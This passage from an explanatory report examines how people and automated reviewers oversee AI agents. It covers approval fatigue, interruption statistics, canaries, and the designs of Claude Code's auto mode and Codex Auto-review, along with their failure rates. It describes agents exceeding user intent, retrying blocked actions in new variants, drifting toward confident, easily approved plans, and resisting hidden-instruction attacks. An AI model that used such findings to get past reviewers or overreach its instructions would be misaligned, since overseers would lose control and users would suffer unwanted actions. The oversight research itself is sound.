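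Patel and colleagues separated the effect of bad advice from ordinary variation by restoring 178 successful runs to the same early point and letting them continue. Without a plan, 10 of them failed. With plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 also failed, so good advice did no measurable harm. With plans from a weaker model, 26 failed. A person who knows less than the agent about the task could do similar damage by intervening.

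Agents may also abandon good advice. Liu and colleagues found that in nearly all of the successes that LivePlan lost, the advice was correct but the agent didn't follow it fully. At step 14 of one task, the adviser named all five changes the repair needed. The agent made some of them, but at step 56 it wrongly decided that one was a mistake and undid it. Because an agent can reverse a correction it has started to follow, an organiser whose agent removes a hall with stairs from the shortlist should check that the hall hasn't returned when the agent asks for her approval.

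### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. InterruptBench used models from 2025, LivePlan improved agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the agent in PAUSE ran on a much weaker model than the one advising it. Models got far better at asking for missing information on HiL-Bench during 2026, so they have probably improved at using corrections too. Stronger agents also leave less for an adviser to fix. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best of the three models gained the least.

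The most recent evidence points the same way. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents that looked up and changed orders in a simulated shop. Whenever an agent proposed a tool call, the program randomly either ran it directly or sent it to GPT-6 Luna for review. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Because the choice was random, the difference in later success measures the effect of the reviews.

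For GPT-5 nano, an older and weaker model, reviews improved both lookups and changes to orders. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups made almost no difference on average, although it helped with those that fetched a customer's account details. The benefit of a correction depends on the model and the action. Developers could run the same experiment on their own workflow to decide which calls a person should review.

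Sawarni and colleagues measured only whether the agent completed its task, so their results don't account for how much harm a mistake does. For GPT-5 nano, they found a clear benefit from reviewing order cancellations but not from reviewing payment changes. The organiser should still review the deposit, since one wrong payment would do her more harm than several failed searches.

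## How well do people answer requests and watch running agents?

Approval prompts and in-situ interventions work only if the person pays attention. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from programmers, who have used agents more than anyone else.

### Approving without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A test of whether people read the prompts has to include a planted command that nobody should approve.

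Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in the person's place. The published totals imply these counts:

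| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). If the testers had checked the commands auto mode let through, they would have stopped only six more, for a total of 89.6%.

Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they missed about five out of six even when they were fresh. Some of the decline may also come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt than those who read, and Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

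The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. People protecting their own files might do better. The commands were also "clearly" dangerous, which suits an automated check. A harmless-looking payment to the wrong account would be harder for such a check to detect. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, and it sells the product that won the comparison. For these reasons, 13.6% shouldn't be treated as a general measure of human review, but auto mode would still be well ahead if people caught four times as many dangerous commands.

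Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded how harmful each action was and whether the user had asked for it. An unrequested action about as harmful as deleting rows from a live database, or worse, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Auto mode would also look safer than it is if the pipeline flags harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual approval sessions.

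Many people turn off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and half of its active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects (some reports had both problems).

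Some approval prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge them. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Plans give much more information, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of them.

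The gap between 39% and 3% exaggerates the difference in care, though. A user can reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, and she usually reviews a plan once per task instead of fifty times.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people review agents' actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers, most of whom were very worried about leaked secrets and unsafe commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unread approvals than the others for six of seven types of action. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones could be higher.

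*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver. It recommends that products not treat them as a sign that the user wants the same decision made automatically next time.

The organiser would therefore be better off with very few prompts, each stating what will happen if she approves. She can judge "Pay €2,700 to the hall by the river, non-refundable" in seconds, but she is less likely to read it if she has just approved sixty web searches.

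### What the rise in interruptions means

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

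But the interruption rate can rise without anyone watching more closely. A user who approves each command can object by refusing one. With automatic approval, she can object during the turn only by intervening. Experienced users may also start longer runs, which leave more time to interrupt. If a person interrupts after any given action with probability h, the chance that she interrupts a turn of n actions is

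$$P = 1 - (1-h)^n$$

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a novice's prompt typically sets off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. If people interrupt 5% of turns that are 5 actions long, the chance of interruption is about 1% per action. Over 12 actions, the same chance would lead to interruptions in 11.6% of turns, which is more than the 9% that Anthropic observed. Longer turns could therefore explain the whole rise in interruptions, and experienced users may even interrupt slightly less often per action.

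This estimate is rough because it combines a study that counts how many sessions a person has had with one that rates how well the person knows the task. That rating depends partly on whether the person corrects Claude or Claude corrects the person, so people who interrupt with corrections are more likely to count as experts. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

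The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interruptions per hour of running time, or the share of serious mistakes that users stopped in time, would be better measures of supervision than interventions per session.

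The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. This may be sensible, since half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Inattention is more worrying in long turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from companies' Claude Code sessions, estimates that the person was active for 30% or less of the turn in only 9% of ordinary turns, but in 83% of the longest 0.1%. The data probably misses people who watch without typing, so people may have been watching some of these turns closely.

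### Agents that ask and people who correct afterwards

Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask the user something more often than the user interrupts it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic treats these stops as a form of oversight, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

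*SWE-chat* found the opposite, with users interrupting more often than the agent asked for clarification. Its September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions. In those with Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. Different definitions may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's results. Anthropic includes stops where the agent offers a choice of approaches, asks for test results or requests passwords, and a count of clarifying questions might leave some of these out. The users also differ, since *SWE-chat* covers only developers who chose to publish their sessions.

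Most feedback in SWE-chat came after the agent had finished. Users pushed back with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure after about 46% of prompts, ten times as often as they interrupted. For code, late feedback is often good enough, because the user can discard the work. Only 59% of agent-written code ended up in the versions users saved. For the organiser, a correction at the end of the turn could come after the deposit has been paid.

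People also can't object to a problem they don't see, and a user who checks that a page loads and complains about its colours can easily miss a security hole. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, users objected about as often as in other sessions. Yet that code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all of it. The projects may differ in other ways, so the agent may not be responsible for the whole gap.

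### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these weaknesses grow with use because "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to supervise it while doing her own job, and it produces plans, tool calls and text faster than she can read them. Most decisions are routine, so she learns to make them by habit and doesn't easily switch to careful thought when an unusual one comes up.

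Over time, she also loses practice. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the skills needed to take over when something unusual happens. An organiser who hasn't compared venues herself for two years may no longer know what a hall for 150 people should cost.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes when they train an agent, the agent learns to write the confident summaries and easily skimmed plans that tired people approve. People then review its next request less carefully.

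This is a position paper, and some steps of its argument have more support than others. Anthropic's testers got worse as the prompts accumulated, which fits the first step. The evidence for a loss of skill over months comes mainly from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts. The feedback loop is a prediction, although *Let the Agent Do It?* supports one of its premises by warning that approvals are poor evidence of what people want.

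Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while a plan is unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Experienced Claude Code users have adapted how they supervise, but the interruption figures don't measure whether the new method catches more mistakes.

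Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, and separate approvers who don't benefit from the result. The person can also write down her own view before she sees the agent's. For example, the organiser could note the price she expects before opening the shortlist, so that she would notice if the €32,130 total was far from it. Reviewers could also check a batch of related actions together once it is finished, instead of checking each action separately.

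Another remedy is the canary, a known error that a company plants to check whether the reviewer notices. The dangerous prompt in Anthropic's study was in effect a single canary. A company could plant one every week and require a break or retraining for reviewers who miss it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

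#### Clearer execution traces

If people miss errors because the record of a run is hard to read, a better record should help. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which shows a coding agent's run as a branching diagram with failed actions in red. In a study, 20 people each answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten recorded runs, five shown as diagrams and five as ordinary logs. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagrams and 76% with the logs, and took 44 seconds per question with the diagrams and 100 with the logs.

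That is a large improvement, but each question told the participants what to look for, whereas someone watching a live run first has to suspect that something is wrong. In a separate test, eight experienced users didn't follow the diagram continuously, but usually began with the conversation and opened the diagram when they wanted to know something specific. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend designing such displays for people who look things up, not for people who watch everything.

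One of these users was building a web application for meal suggestions and noticed only at the end that the agent had picked the wrong visual style. He went back to the step before the building began, kept the earlier discussion and told the agent to agree on the design first. The diagram made the correction easier but didn't help him notice the problem sooner.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but don't expect them to be enough. Explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgement, and people rarely study them in detail. VibeTrace avoids some of these problems by showing the agent's recorded actions instead of its own account of them. The 12 developers Yan and colleagues interviewed beforehand had questioned such accounts.

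#### More bearable oversight work

Faas and colleagues studied whether an interface can keep people interested over a longer time. For three months, they followed eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 statistics students. The tutors read at least five conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. They read the chats afterwards, so they couldn't intervene in one that was going wrong.

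The tutors found the work repetitive, and one called it "boring". Not knowing whether their comments changed anything troubled them most. In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues gave them a new interface and revised the assistant's instructions based on their comments. The tutors liked choosing which conversations to read and sharing odd ones with each other. But they were still unsure whether their comments mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing link between a comment and its effect.

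With eight people and no comparison group, the study can't show how much each change helped, and it didn't test whether the tutors caught more errors. It does suggest an advantage of in-situ interventions, which is that people can see what their interventions do. When the organiser types "step-free access", she can see the agent's next search change. She gets much less feedback from approving requests. After allowing fifty harmless searches, she has learned nothing about whether she would have noticed a harmful one, unless somebody plants a canary (a harmful request added as a test).

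### When a model answers for the person

The automated reviewer goes further than these remedies because it takes most approvals away from the person. Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles an action:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later.
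2. For everything else, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks when in doubt.
3. If it decides to block, it examines the action again with written reasoning, and it often lets the action through after all.
4. If the block stands, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the person.

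The second look reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, but it also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true value of the second rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and removes tool results so that text on a web page can't influence the reviewer directly. When a lead agent hands a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so every resulting action would seem authorised. The reviewer therefore compares the task with the user's messages at the hand-over, while it still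 has them.

OpenAI has built something similar for Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks for approval when an action would reach outside it. A separate agent answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes who reviews the requests but leaves the sandbox's limits the same. If the reviewer refuses, the main agent has to find a substantially safer way or ask the user.

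OpenAI's reason for separating the two roles is that training the main agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. The organiser is under similar pressure because she approves the payment and also wants the booking finished.

#### What oversight gains

The automated reviewer isn't subject to fatigue, and its block rate in Anthropic's study stayed the same however long the session lasted. It also answers while the agent works, so approvals avoid the long waits that a person's replies can cause.

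The remaining prompts can also be more worth reading. Suppose five of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A person who reviews every command reads 995 harmless prompts to find those five. At the rates that Anthropic measured, auto mode's reviewer would block about four of the five, along with about four harmless commands. If a person saw only the blocked commands, about half of the prompts would be for dangerous ones. Auto mode doesn't work quite like this, because the agent tries another way before the program asks the person, but she can still expect far fewer prompts.

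Automated review can also make attacks hidden in text that the agent reads less likely to succeed. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% succeeded with no reviewer and 5.8% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Anthropic's latest models also resisted almost all of them without it, so these results are weak evidence of the reviewer's effect. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

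#### What oversight loses

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could take "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems also missed some cases where an agent exceeded deliberately ambiguous instructions.

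The person who wrote a request knows what she meant by it. For example, an organiser who wrote "Sort out the hall by the river" knows whether that includes a non-refundable deposit, while a reviewer has to guess.

Repeated attempts add to the risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after a refusal. If an agent tried three equally dangerous variants, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 43% of the time. This figure is pessimistic because real agents often choose something safer, but it shows why the limit on consecutive blocks matters.

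The reviewer also gives fewer kinds of answer. It can only allow or refuse an action, while the organiser can lower the deposit or explain that the ceiling includes tax. If an agent asks which hall she prefers, she still has to answer.

Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes changes, but most testers in its own study didn't review carefully. The organiser could let the automated reviewer handle the searches and emails. She could then review the deposit herself, since one prompt with the amount, the hall and the refund terms is short enough to read carefully.

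She could also catch a mistake there that the reviewer would miss. Suppose she has asked for step-free access, and the agent acknowledges this but still tries to book the hall up the stairs. The reviewer sees her message and the payment call, but not the hall's web page, which mentions the stairs, because the page is a tool result. The payment is within the budget and for a task she requested, so the reviewer has no reason to block it.
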